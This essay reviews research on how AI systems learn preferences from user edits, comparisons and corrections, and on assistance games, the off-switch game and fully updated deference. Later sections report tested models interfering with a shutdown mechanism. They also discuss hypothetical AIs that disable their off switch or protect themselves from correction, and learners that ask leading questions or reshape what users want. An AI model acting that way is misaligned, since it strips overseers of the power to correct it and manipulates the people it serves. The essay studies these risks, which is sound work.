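Much of the later work builds on PRELUDE, a framework that Gao, Taymanov and colleagues introduced in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024). In each round, the user supplies a context, such as an article to summarise, the assistant writes a draft, and the user edits it. PRELUDE measures the size of the edit by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the user would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version. The assistant's objective is to keep the total distance over all rounds low. Gao and colleagues assume that a hidden preference drives the edits and can be described in words, such as "bullet points, brief".

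Their method, CIPHER, leaves the language model itself unchanged and keeps a written record of its guesses:

1. Find the past contexts most similar to the current one, along with the preferences inferred there.
2. Merge those preferences into one and write a draft to fit it.
3. If the user's edit exceeds a tolerance, ask the language model which preference would explain it, and store the answer.
4. If she changes little or nothing, store the preference that guided the draft.

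The user can read these guesses and fix them directly. But CIPHER has no version space, because the language model keeps only one explanation for each edit. The last step also treats a light edit as approval, which is risky if the user didn't read the draft closely.

GPT-4 simulated the user in the main experiments, with a different hidden preference for each kind of document. The table gives the total edit distance over 200 rounds, using the best version of each method for each task.

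| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Past edits supplied as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Applying one preference to every document made the summaries worse than no learning, so the assistant has to learn when a preference applies as well as what it is.

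These totals are a poor guide to the number of corrections. The share of drafts that the simulated user left unedited rose only slightly over time, so much of the reduction must have come from smaller edits. CIPHER improved much less by the measure used in a mistake bound, which counts every correction equally.

Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much an error matters. Adding a missing "not" may change only one token, while turning a paragraph into bullet points can change dozens. A learner that minimises edit distance will therefore give more weight to the formatting than to the missing "not".

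### When people do the editing

Gao and colleagues also ran small checks with people. In one, three people edited a mix of drafts and left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those written with the true preference. But the researchers had told the editors which preference to apply.

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE twice, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people. Each person revised ten summaries for either children watching television or busy managers.

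In the simulation, both learning methods beat the baseline after one round of editing, then stopped improving. When people did the editing, supplying their past edits as examples brought no significant improvement between the first summary and the last. The other method, which kept a running list of preferences, did improve, but only eight people used it, and all seem to have mostly just cut sentences. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method helped.

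Gröner and Chiou's study is weak evidence against learning from edits, because they excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, including 16 who had left the first summary unchanged. Their methods also lacked CIPHER's search for similar contexts, and they used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The study is better evidence that simulated users can be misleading. For the children's summaries, people's versions averaged 88 tokens, while the simulated user's averaged 157. GPT-4o detected that one person had shortened a summary significantly, but it recorded no target length, so later summaries were no shorter.

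People's ratings of the drafts also correlated only weakly with how much they then edited them (about −0.32 with edit distance). Gröner and Chiou suggest that seeing a finished draft encourages people to make the smallest acceptable change, in which case their edits reveal only part of what they want.

### What the language model already assumes

One example may have been enough in the simulation because GPT-4o played both the assistant and the user. A language model already has a prior over which preferences are common and which go together, and this can greatly reduce the number of corrections it needs.

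To see how, give each candidate objective $r$ a starting weight $p(r)$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let the learner propose the option that has the greatest remaining weight behind it. The halving argument then applies to the weights instead of the number of candidates. If $r^*$ is the true objective, the limit on the number of corrections $M$ becomes

$$M \le \log_2\frac{1}{p(r^*)}.$$

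With a million equally likely candidate objectives, the limit is still 19 corrections. It falls to 3 if the language model gives the true objective a probability of one in eight, and rises to 29 if that probability is one in a billion. People with common tastes therefore need to make fewer corrections, but people with unusual tastes may need to make more than if the learner treated all candidates as equally likely.

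The prior also determines which explanation the model favors when the edits fit more than one equally well. Suppose a user deletes jokes from emails to clients. She may want a formal tone, or she may just dislike jokes. If the model initially treats formality as 20 times as likely, that ratio will be the same after a hundred deletions, because both explanations fit every deletion equally well. Its drafts will become stiff and stay that way unless she corrects the stiffness too.

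A simulated user that shares the assistant's assumptions can make the assistant seem to learn faster than it would from people. In Gröner and Chiou's simulation, GPT-4o's ordinary summaries were already close to what GPT-4o, as the simulated user, considered right for chief executives. With human users, it failed to capture the informal style they wanted for children. Gao and colleagues also used GPT-4 as both the assistant and the simulated user, so their results may overstate how quickly an assistant learns from people.

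### Training on a log of edits

Newer work goes beyond CIPHER in two directions: some systems keep notes across sessions, and others change the language model itself. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study the second approach, which is to fine-tune the model on a log of drafts and edits. They use the same edit in three ways:

- as a demonstration, by training the model to write the edited text
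- as a comparison, by training it to prefer the edited text to the draft
- as a cost, by training it to write drafts that need less editing

Their main assumption concerns how people edit. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the chance that the user changes draft $y$ to $y'$ in context $x$, and let $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ be the chance that an ideal assistant would write $y$. The *balance equation* says that

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

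If the ideal assistant would write a particular bulleted version 60% of the time and a particular paragraph 20% of the time, the user is three times as likely to change the paragraph into the bulleted version as to do the reverse.

This assumption justifies reading edits as comparisons. A log can contain the pair $y, y'$ because the original assistant wrote $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or because the opposite happened. Let $\pi_0$ be the original assistant and $c(x, y)$ the average amount of editing that $y$ needs. The ideal assistant stays fairly close to the original but favours drafts that need less editing, with $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$. Substituting this into the balance equation makes $\pi_0$ cancel, and the chance that $y'$ is the edited version becomes

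$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c(x,y) - c(x,y'))/\beta}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with less editing in place of higher reward.

However, the balance equation does not account for effort. If a user likes two versions equally well, and one has an extra sentence, then under the equation she is as likely to add the sentence as to delete it. But deleting takes a second and writing may take a minute, so she will probably delete it more often. The learner will then wrongly infer that she prefers short drafts. The people who mostly cut sentences in the study by Gröner and Chiou may have done so because cutting took less effort.

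Misra and colleagues prove a guarantee for each use of edits. If the model chooses among $N$ possible ways of writing, the number of edits that is enough grows with $\log N$ in all three cases, and with $1/\epsilon^2$ for a tolerance of $\epsilon$. The guarantees differ in other respects:

- **Demonstrations** leave an error that more data can't remove, because the model learns to write like someone who has only partly fixed a draft. If she reaches the best version with probability at least $\gamma$, her edits close at least a share $\gamma$ of the gap between the original assistant and the ideal one. With $\gamma = 0.2$, up to 80% of the gap may remain.
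- **Comparisons** avoid this error, but the log has to cover the kinds of drafts on which the possible ways of writing differ.
- **Costs** don't require the balance equation. They may need far more edits if the cost is complicated or the original assistant rarely writes good drafts.

All three guarantees assume realizability, here meaning that the ideal way of writing is among the $N$.

The experiments again used simulated users, but this time a different model (Qwen 3) edited drafts written by the assistant (Llama 3.1). A "strong" user applied all her preferences in every edit, and a "weak" user applied only some of them. The logs held 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails. The table gives the average edit distance on 200 new tasks, as a share of the draft's length. A strong user always did the final editing.

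| Training method | Summaries, strong user's log | Summaries, weak user's log | Emails, strong user's log | Emails, weak user's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Trained separately, chosen during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

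As the theory predicts, demonstrations helped much less when the edits were partial. Comparisons were more robust to partial edits, but on one log they made the summaries worse than they were without training. The method in the last row keeps all the trained models and gradually favours the one whose output the current user edits least. It never did very badly, and it doesn't require knowing in advance how thoroughly people edit. Misra and colleagues didn't test training on costs, and they left a study with people to future work.

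A person who edits ten drafts a day would take more than five years to produce 20,000 edited drafts. Fine-tuning on this scale is therefore more practical with edits pooled from many people, whose preferences may differ.

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) had already treated edits as comparisons in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. They extended the coactive regret bound from weighted sums to any method that learns from comparisons. On three benchmarks, models learned faster from improved drafts than from comparisons between two of their own drafts. One likely reason is that an edit can contain something the model wouldn't have generated.

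### Picking from a fixed pool

An assistant can also write many versions and help the user find the best one. UserAlign, the method of Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, does this by shrinking a version space, though it learns from comparisons and not edits. For each request, a model produces a pool of 20 texts or 40 images. A second model describes each response by 64 or 512 features, and the user's objective is a weighted sum of these. UserAlign then works as follows:

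1. Find the weights that best fit her answers so far, and take the response that scores highest under them.
2. Find the response that could beat it by the most under any weights still possible, and ask her to compare the two.
3. Remove the weights that her answer contradicts.
4. Stop when no response could beat the current favourite by more than a set tolerance.

Pădurean and colleagues first prove that a more cautious version of UserAlign, which allows for random mistakes, finds a nearly best response with high probability. But the proven limit on how many comparisons it needs grows at least with the square of the pool size, and in practice it learns slowly. UserAlign itself treats every answer as true. They defend this assumption on the grounds that people usually have clear and stable preferences during a short session. If a user's answers contradict each other and no weights remain, UserAlign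 uses the weights that fit the answers best.

A study tested UserAlign with 960 people recruited online. The table shows how often participants who followed their own tastes preferred UserAlign's chosen response over the model's standard one.

| Task | Comparisons | UserAlign | Learning from random pairs | Random response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food suggestions | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% | 43.8% |
| Food suggestions | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 43.8% |
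| Images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% | 42.3% |
| Images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% | 42.3% |

Asking any questions at all produced most of the benefit. Choosing the questions well added about nine percentage points for food after ten comparisons, but the advantage for images was small enough to be due to chance. The figures were higher, up to 90%, when people played an assigned character, perhaps because a short description is easier to satisfy than a person's own tastes.

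UserAlign can work with so few answers because it only has to tell the responses in the pool apart. In principle, five truthful comparisons can single out one of 20 responses, and six can single out one of 40. A method without features could have the user compare the winner so far with each new response, which takes 19 or 39 comparisons. UserAlign used about half as many, though a response that beats the standard one isn't necessarily the user's favourite. It starts again with every request, so a false answer affects only that request, but nothing UserAlign has learned carries over to the next.

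### Corrections in words

People can also say what is wrong. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) describes a robot that wipes a table. It should wipe away almonds gently and marker ink firmly, but it doesn't yet know these words. When its teacher says "no, gently", the robot can infer that its last wipe wasn't gentle and that something about the situation calls for gentleness.

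Suppose the robot can wipe at two speeds, with two levels of force and in two directions, and already knows what "gently" means. After a firm wipe, "no" rules out only one of the eight combinations, while "no, gently" rules out all four firm ones.

Even so, "no, gently" doesn't specify when the robot should be gentle. Appelgren and Lascarides test this with coloured shapes. If the robot gets this correction on a red square, the rule might apply to red things, to squares, or only to red squares. The robot raises its confidence in all three rules and waits for later evidence. If the teacher later says "yes" to a firm action on a red circle, the rule about red things becomes less likely. A fuller correction, "No, when you see red squares do it gently", would have settled the question immediately.

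Appelgren and Lascarides report that their learner did better when it used what a coherent correction implies. This fits the idea that an informative correction teaches faster than a bare "no", but their teacher always told the truth and the task was abstract.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 logged conversations with chatbots. More than half of the messages later in the conversations contained feedback. Users rephrased a request, asked for missing information, or pointed out an error, sometimes saying how to fix it. They rarely praised the chatbot, and sometimes they praised it for complying with a harmful request.

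GPT-4o-mini missed almost two-thirds of this feedback when Liu and colleagues used it to search whole conversations. A correction doesn't always lead to a better answer. In logs from a public chatbot-comparison site, an automated judge given the user's complaint chose the chatbot's second reply over its first only 58% of the time. Training a model on the content of complaints improved its answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

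Learning from words can work in a narrower setting. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), the model labels users' replies in its past conversations as positive, neutral or negative, using cues such as "no", "not" and "undo", and then learns from those labels. Over thousands of interactions with people, the share of tasks it completed rose from 31% to 82%.

### Do people have to repeat themselves?

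Some people expect an assistant to remember earlier sessions when it can't. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who tried to resume work on a script and insisted they had already supplied it. In another conversation, the assistant offered to continue a discussion it had no record of.

People sometimes have to repeat corrections within a single session too. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, includes one in which the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite several corrections. An agent may also acknowledge a correction without acting on it. In tests reported in *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections on coding tasks but changed their behaviour after 86.4%. On writing tasks, they acknowledged fewer corrections (84.0%) than they acted on (94.3%).

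*TellOnce* (2026) uses real cases of people correcting coding agents to show that agents may repeat a mistake even when the earlier correction is available to them. Its method turns each correction into a rule that states when it applies, then gives agents the relevant rules in later tasks. With this method, agents repeated far fewer mistakes and did their tasks about as well as before, but the corrections in these tests came from simulated users.

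An agent's memory can also record a user's silence as approval. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited two agents' long-term notes after the agents had processed past conversations. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, the agents had recorded 86–100% as confirmed information or facts about the user.

Once a claim is in an agent's notes, retracting it in conversation helps little. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) measured how often an agent later failed on related questions. For one agent, two turns of retracting the claim lowered the failure rate from 36.3% to 33.6%, while two turns of editing the notes lowered it to 30.3%. One strong instruction not to save the claim worked about as well as editing the notes afterwards.

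Simpler feedback has been tested with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that when Meta trained a model to earn more "Love" reactions, these rose by 28% in those tests. But a reaction only rates a reply and doesn't show what would have been better.

No published study appears to have followed real users for months to count how often they repeat a correction, or to have tested whether they make fewer corrections when an assistant has memory. Wan and colleagues come close. They used real conversation histories to test whether preferences from earlier conversations help a model meet a user's requirements sooner. They report that the model's answers matched users' intentions better, but the test was offline, so the users never saw the new answers and could not correct them.

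## Whether the results carry over to human values

The people in these studies taught robots to get past obstacles and assistants to write shorter emails. Human values cover far more, but the counting argument still applies. If a person's values are among the candidates, the number of corrections needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. An objective that takes $k$ bits to write down is one of $2^k$ candidates, so a learner that halves the set with each correction needs at most $k$ corrections. If a page of 2,500 characters (20,000 bits) could state someone's values, such a learner could pick it out from all $2^{20{,}000}$ possible pages with at most 20,000 corrections, though that is a lot for one person to give.

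An example from an online discussion shows how such a set might shrink. A medical AI starts with four candidate values: cancer is good, cancer is bad, healthy years of life are good, and healthy years of life are bad. It asks a programmer whether removing a tumour is good. She says yes, which leaves "cancer is bad" and "healthy years are good". It then asks whether killing everyone is good, since that would also end cancer. She says no, so after two answers only "healthy years are good" remains, and the AI would not kill everyone to end cancer.

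The method works only if the programmer's real values are among the candidates and no answer removes them by accident. Whoever chose the four candidates had already ruled out most other possible values. If the AI had also asked whether to force everyone onto a healthy diet, a programmer who values freedom would have said no, leaving no candidates. A more general set might include her real values, but it would be harder to split evenly with simple questions. The AI also can't learn from her answer about "killing everyone" unless it understands the phrase as she does.

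### Why a machine might welcome correction

Counting corrections assumes that the machine lets people correct it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give it a reason to do so, using what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a hidden parameter $\theta$. The person knows $\theta$, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. If the robot learns that she wants coffee in the morning, its goal should be for her to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

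Since both benefit if the robot learns $\theta$, the person may teach it by choosing an action that is worse for her in the short run. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. She makes two items, and then the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.52$ and she considers only the value of her own items, she makes two paperclips. The robot might then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that infers she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

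Teaching of this kind can mislead a learner that takes every choice literally. When the person makes one of each instead of two paperclips, she seems to show that $\theta$ is at most 0.5, so such a learner would rule out her true value. The robot therefore has to know whether she is teaching or just doing her work.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the same idea to shutdown. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Let $U$ be the value of the plan to her, and zero the value of switching off. If she always decides correctly, announcing the plan beats the robot's next best choice by

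$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}.$$

The gain from leaving the human in control is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. Suppose a travel assistant is considering a non-refundable holiday that it estimates has a 70% chance of being worth 100 euros to its user and a 30% chance of leaving her 200 euros worse off. Booking at once is worth 10 euros on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. Letting her decide is worth 70 euros on average, because she will stop the booking if it is bad. Leaving her in control is therefore worth 60 euros more than booking at once.

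The robot defers because it can learn something about $U$ from the human's decision. If it thought she pressed the switch at random, it would gain nothing by waiting for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone.

When people make mistakes, a machine has less reason to defer to them as their corrections teach it what they want. In an original calculation with the holiday example, the assistant should at first let the user decide unless she is wrong more than 46% of the time. Once it is 99% sure that she would like the holiday, it should let her decide only if she is wrong less than 2% of the time.

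Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $h(U)$ is the chance that she lets the plan go ahead, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[h'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{she overrides the robot's best guess}).$$

The first term is large if the robot is unsure and her decisions depend strongly on how good the plan is. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her interventions were random. Designers can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would be of little use. In the paper's simulations, adding unnecessary uncertainty reduced the robot's value to the person, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

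*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that in a version where the robot and the person have different information, even a robot that shares the person's aims may resist being switched off, because it may know something about the situation that she doesn't.

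There is some evidence that assistance games can work with very large sets of goals. *The Oversight Game* also describes Assistance Zero, a program that helped effectively in the building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The halving limit for that many candidates is 1,328 corrections. But a goal in Minecraft is something to build, and a program can check whether it is finished, which is not possible with human values.

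### Values or errors of judgement

Every method so far assumes something about how people's choices relate to what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that behaviour alone can't justify any such assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. A learner sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

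Suppose a user always changes flights to trains. She may like trains and choose well, or she may like flights and always choose what she likes least. Both explanations predict the same corrections, so no correction can show which is true.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. "She likes flights and always chooses the worst option" is the sensible explanation with two minus signs added, so it takes hardly any longer to write down. An even simpler explanation is that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does. A realistic account has to list her biases, which makes it longer than either a perfectly rational or a perfectly indifferent one. (This depends on the language in which one measures length, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.)

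Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, and it still can't tell what she wants. Well-chosen tasks therefore can't resolve this ambiguity, though they can resolve ordinary ambiguity about weights. If no reward function is ruled out, then whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

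Their solution is to add *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as a mistake that don't come from the observations. People share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. This is a good reply to the claim that values can't be learned at all. For example, nobody seriously believes that train passengers secretly hate trains, so a designer can rule that out.

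The harder cases are ones where reasonable people disagree. Suppose someone tells her assistant at one in the morning to play another episode, and regrets it at breakfast. She may value staying up and regret it only because she is tired, or she may value sleep and have little willpower at night. Asking her at breakfast settles this only if the learner assumes that she judges better at breakfast than at night, and observing more late nights won't show whether that assumption is right.

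### One mistake can be too many

A limit of 19 mistakes keeps the total loss to 950 euros if each mistake costs at most 50 euros, but it offers very little protection if one of the 19 could delete the only copy of someone's thesis.

A learner can avoid this by acting only when all the remaining candidates agree and asking otherwise. As long as the true objective is among them and the person answers correctly, it never does anything she would object to, but it interrupts her much more often. In the earlier example of a user who wants the train on all but one of a million routes, a learner that just books trains needs one correction, while the cautious learner has to ask about each new route until it finds the exception, which can take 999,999 questions.

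As a compromise, the learner could ask only when a mistake would be irreversible. If mistakes on 50 routes would be irreversible, 50 questions are enough. But someone has to know which 50 routes those are, and the person has to notice the danger when asked. I expect this to work better for deleting files than for tasks like giving medical advice, where the harm may not be visible in advance.

Some of the most serious mistakes prevent further corrections. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested tool-using AI models in environments with an explicit shutdown mechanism. Some of the models interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish a task, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). These test results don't show that the models wanted to survive. But an agent that did the same outside a test would be exceeding its authority,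 and a mistake bound assumes that the person can still correct the agent after a mistake.

### When the machine has learned enough

The off-switch argument assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption matters, because a robot that could learn in other ways might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself.

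Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that considers three equally likely theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch, which rules out blue. The AI can then pick one of the other two theories, with a 50% chance of being right, or make half of each and get 50% of the possible value for certain. If people left to themselves would achieve more than 50% of that value, the AI does better by letting them switch it off. With a million theories left instead of two, people would need to achieve only a tiny share of the value for this to be true.

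But the AI can also stay on, find out which theory is right, and then act on it. By its own standards, this is better than being switched off, because it expects to get nearly all of the possible value. If people actually want neither paperclips nor staples, it will keep investigating the wrong question and then act on the answer. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an extreme version, in which an advanced AI takes its programmers apart to learn everything about what they want.

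Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI and a co-author of both papers on assistance games, disputes this. The AI in the example is certain of something false, which he says could happen only if its designers gave every other objective a probability of zero. He argues that a sensible AI would start with a broad range of possible objectives and act cautiously while unsure. If that range left out the true objective but included a very similar one, so that people got 99.9% of the value they could have had, he thinks they would probably still be far better off than without the AI.

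Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answers that the AI doesn't have to be certain. It stops learning when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, and it can predict when that will happen and protect itself beforehand. He also thinks any rule people currently know how to write for inferring values would arrive at values far from the real ones.

The disagreement is therefore largely about misspecification. If the true objective is among the candidates and the AI reads the evidence correctly, it defers less only because it has less to learn. But if the true objective is missing, the AI defers least when it most needs correcting. Russell's 99.9% is reassuring only if a nearly right model of a person leads to nearly right decisions. It may not, as the earlier example of a user who presses the wrong button 1% of the time shows.

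Even a fairly simple learner can discount corrections. Suppose it considers one objective a million times as likely as another and assumes that 10% of corrections are wrong. Each correction that favours the second objective divides those odds by nine, so a person has to make seven in a row before the learner considers the second objective more likely. If neither objective is right, the person could go on correcting the learner forever without teaching it the right one.

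Some researchers look for ways to make a machine accept shutdown without relying on its uncertainty. A theorem by Elliott Thornley (2024), discussed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), shows why this is difficult. It covers agents whose preferences are transitive, don't depend on which options are available, and concern only what results, not whether anyone has tampered with the shutdown button. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will prevent people from pressing it. If it prefers what it expects to happen when somebody does, it will press the button itself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the person's wish to switch the machine off as independent of her preferences about its task. The "non-Archimedean" utilities in the title can give one aim strict priority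 over another, like the travel assistant's lexicographic orders, so if shutdown came first, no benefit from the task could outweigh a command to shut down.

### A learner that shapes its own lessons

A machine that never touches its off switch can still influence what people tell it. In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the learner already has values, which can give it a reason to manipulate the learning process.

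Suppose an assistant gets 10 points for satisfying a user who wants frequent trips and 4 for satisfying one who wants few. It considers both equally likely, so it expects 7 points if it asks a neutral question. It could instead ask a leading question, to which 90% of users say "frequent" whatever they want. If it treats the answer as the truth, it expects 9.4 points, so it has a reason to ask the leading question.

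A learner that knows the question is leading has no such reason. Both kinds of user are equally likely to say "frequent", so the answer leaves its beliefs at 50-50. Armstrong argues that agents with probabilities over utility functions can avoid manipulation completely. But the learner needs an accurate model of its own influence, which is harder to get when the influence is subtle. People searching for housing added fewer preferences when the system showed them a narrower range of offers, even though nobody had tried to manipulate them.

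An assistant could also change what she wants. If it books frequent trips until she comes to enjoy them, "frequent" becomes a truthful answer. The original assistance game doesn't cover this case, because $\theta$ never changes.

### People who are inconsistent or still finding out

In an assistance game, the person observes her own reward function before she acts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that she could then solve the game efficiently by sending the function's parameters to the machine, so that both of them optimise it. Real people can't do this, partly because they don't always act on what they want and partly because they may not yet know what they want. Two recent papers study these problems separately.

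*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides deliberately whether to engage with something but impulsively how long to stay. The algorithm's only objective is to keep her engaged. In one example, she plays music while working. Calm music suits her better, but she listens longer to songs by her favourite singer, so an algorithm that treats listening time as approval will play the singer.

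She can correct the algorithm by refusing the singer's songs. If those songs keep her listening for 30 minutes and calm music for 10, she has to accept the singer less than a third of the time before calm music becomes the better choice for the algorithm. But each refusal costs her something, because she likes the singer too. Let $r_b$ be the value to her of calm music and $r_a$ the value of the singer. If other listeners' habits mean that the algorithm plays the singer by default, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks ahead by more than

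$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

interactions. Shirali calls the horizon she needs the *burden of alignment*. It is two interactions if the values are 10 and 5, but ten if they are 10 and 9. Users who don't look that far ahead end up serving the algorithm's aim instead of their own.

A button that lets her signal disinterest reduces the burden, even though pressing it has a small cost. With values of 10 and 9 and a cost of 0.5, the horizon falls from 10 interactions to 7.5. This supports giving people an explicit way to correct a system, even if it takes a little effort. However, the result is a proof about a simplified model, not a study of users. It assumes that people know what they value, that their interests stay fixed during a session, and that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves. In the music example, the listener may want the singer in the evening, so a correct inference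 from the working day may not hold then.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies someone who doesn't yet know what she likes, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. Her reward function is fixed, and she learns it by experience. The system sees which films she chooses but not how much she enjoys them.

Their first model assumes only that her choices improve, so that her average loss compared with always making the best choice falls to zero. The system can do almost as well as she does by copying her previous choice. With rewards between 0 and 1, its total loss is at most 1 more than the limit on hers. But it can't learn her wider preferences. If she always picks thrillers, she may love them and hate everything else, or she may like all films equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a falling average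 error in this case, however long it watches her. A system that has only learned to copy her has no basis for suggesting a film when there are no thrillers.

Their second model assumes that she follows the Boltzmann formula and that her own estimates approach the truth. Her less frequent choices are then informative. If she picks thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30%, the system infers that thrillers are better by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, when $\beta = 1$. If she learns at a reasonable rate, the system's total error over $T$ choices grows roughly as $\sqrt{T \log T}$, so the average error per choice shrinks. The guarantee requires a known $\beta$ and requires her to try every option, and it is weak for options she rarely picks.

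This method counts early and late choices equally, so the early experiments matter less as the record grows. Strict elimination would handle such a person badly. If she tried a comedy first and only later discovered she preferred thrillers, her first choice would already have ruled out her true preferences.

Neither paper covers values that really change. If the learner knew when the values changed, it could start again each time. With a million candidates and ten changes, this would raise the halving limit from 19 corrections to 209. Without that knowledge, the learner can't easily distinguish a change of mind from a slip. It is also not obvious that the learner should treat someone's latest values as her real ones if it helped to produce them.

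### Whose corrections count

An assistance game has one person in it, but many of the systems that people hope to align will serve millions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups with competing aims as a possible extension, and the off-switch paper leaves the case of a second person to future work.

The simplest approach, one version space for everybody, can fail after two corrections. Suppose two colleagues share a travel assistant. One changes a flight to a train because she puts low emissions first, and the other changes that train back to the flight because he puts low cost first. Neither made a mistake, and the assistant's candidates included both of their objectives, but no strict priority order fits both corrections, so the version space is empty.

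A learner that treats disagreement as noise keeps its version space from emptying, but it counts the minority's preferences as mistakes. Suppose 70 of 100 corrections favour trains and 30 favour flights, each from a different person. A learner that assumes one shared objective and a 30% error rate will put the odds in favour of trains at about 500 trillion to one. It will be almost certain that "the user" prefers trains, and it will be wrong about 30 of the 100 people. People who make more corrections also have more influence, whether or not they have more at stake.

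Sometimes a group has no single objective to find. Suppose the three candidate rankings from the earlier example, $a, b, c$ and $b, c, a$ and $c, a, b$, belong to three different people. If the system proposes $a$, two of the three would change it to $c$. Two would then change $c$ to $b$, and two would change $b$ back to $a$, so a system that follows the majority would be corrected forever. This is Condorcet's paradox, and more learning does not resolve it.

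Keeping a separate version space for each person avoids these contradictions. Each version space then represents the objectives that one person might have. For 1,000 people and a million candidates, the limit is 19 corrections each, or 19,000 in total. The system still needs a rule for combining the version spaces when it makes a single decision for everyone, and people's corrections to their own proposals don't supply one. Someone has to decide whether the rule should count everyone equally, give more weight to stronger preferences, or protect certain interests from the majority. Letting people correct the rule might help, but someone would still have to decide whose corrections count.

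In Shirali's model, an algorithm that seems to serve each person separately starts from information about all its users, so other people's habits determine whether someone with unusual tastes can steer it easily.

### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

All these results concern what a system can infer. In the mathematics, the learner acts on its best candidate because the designer defined it that way, but the results don't show whether a real system would do the same. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* calls learning people's true utility function the easy step, since even a permanently misaligned agent would try to learn it for its own purposes. Similarly, a fraudster benefits from knowing exactly what the victim values.

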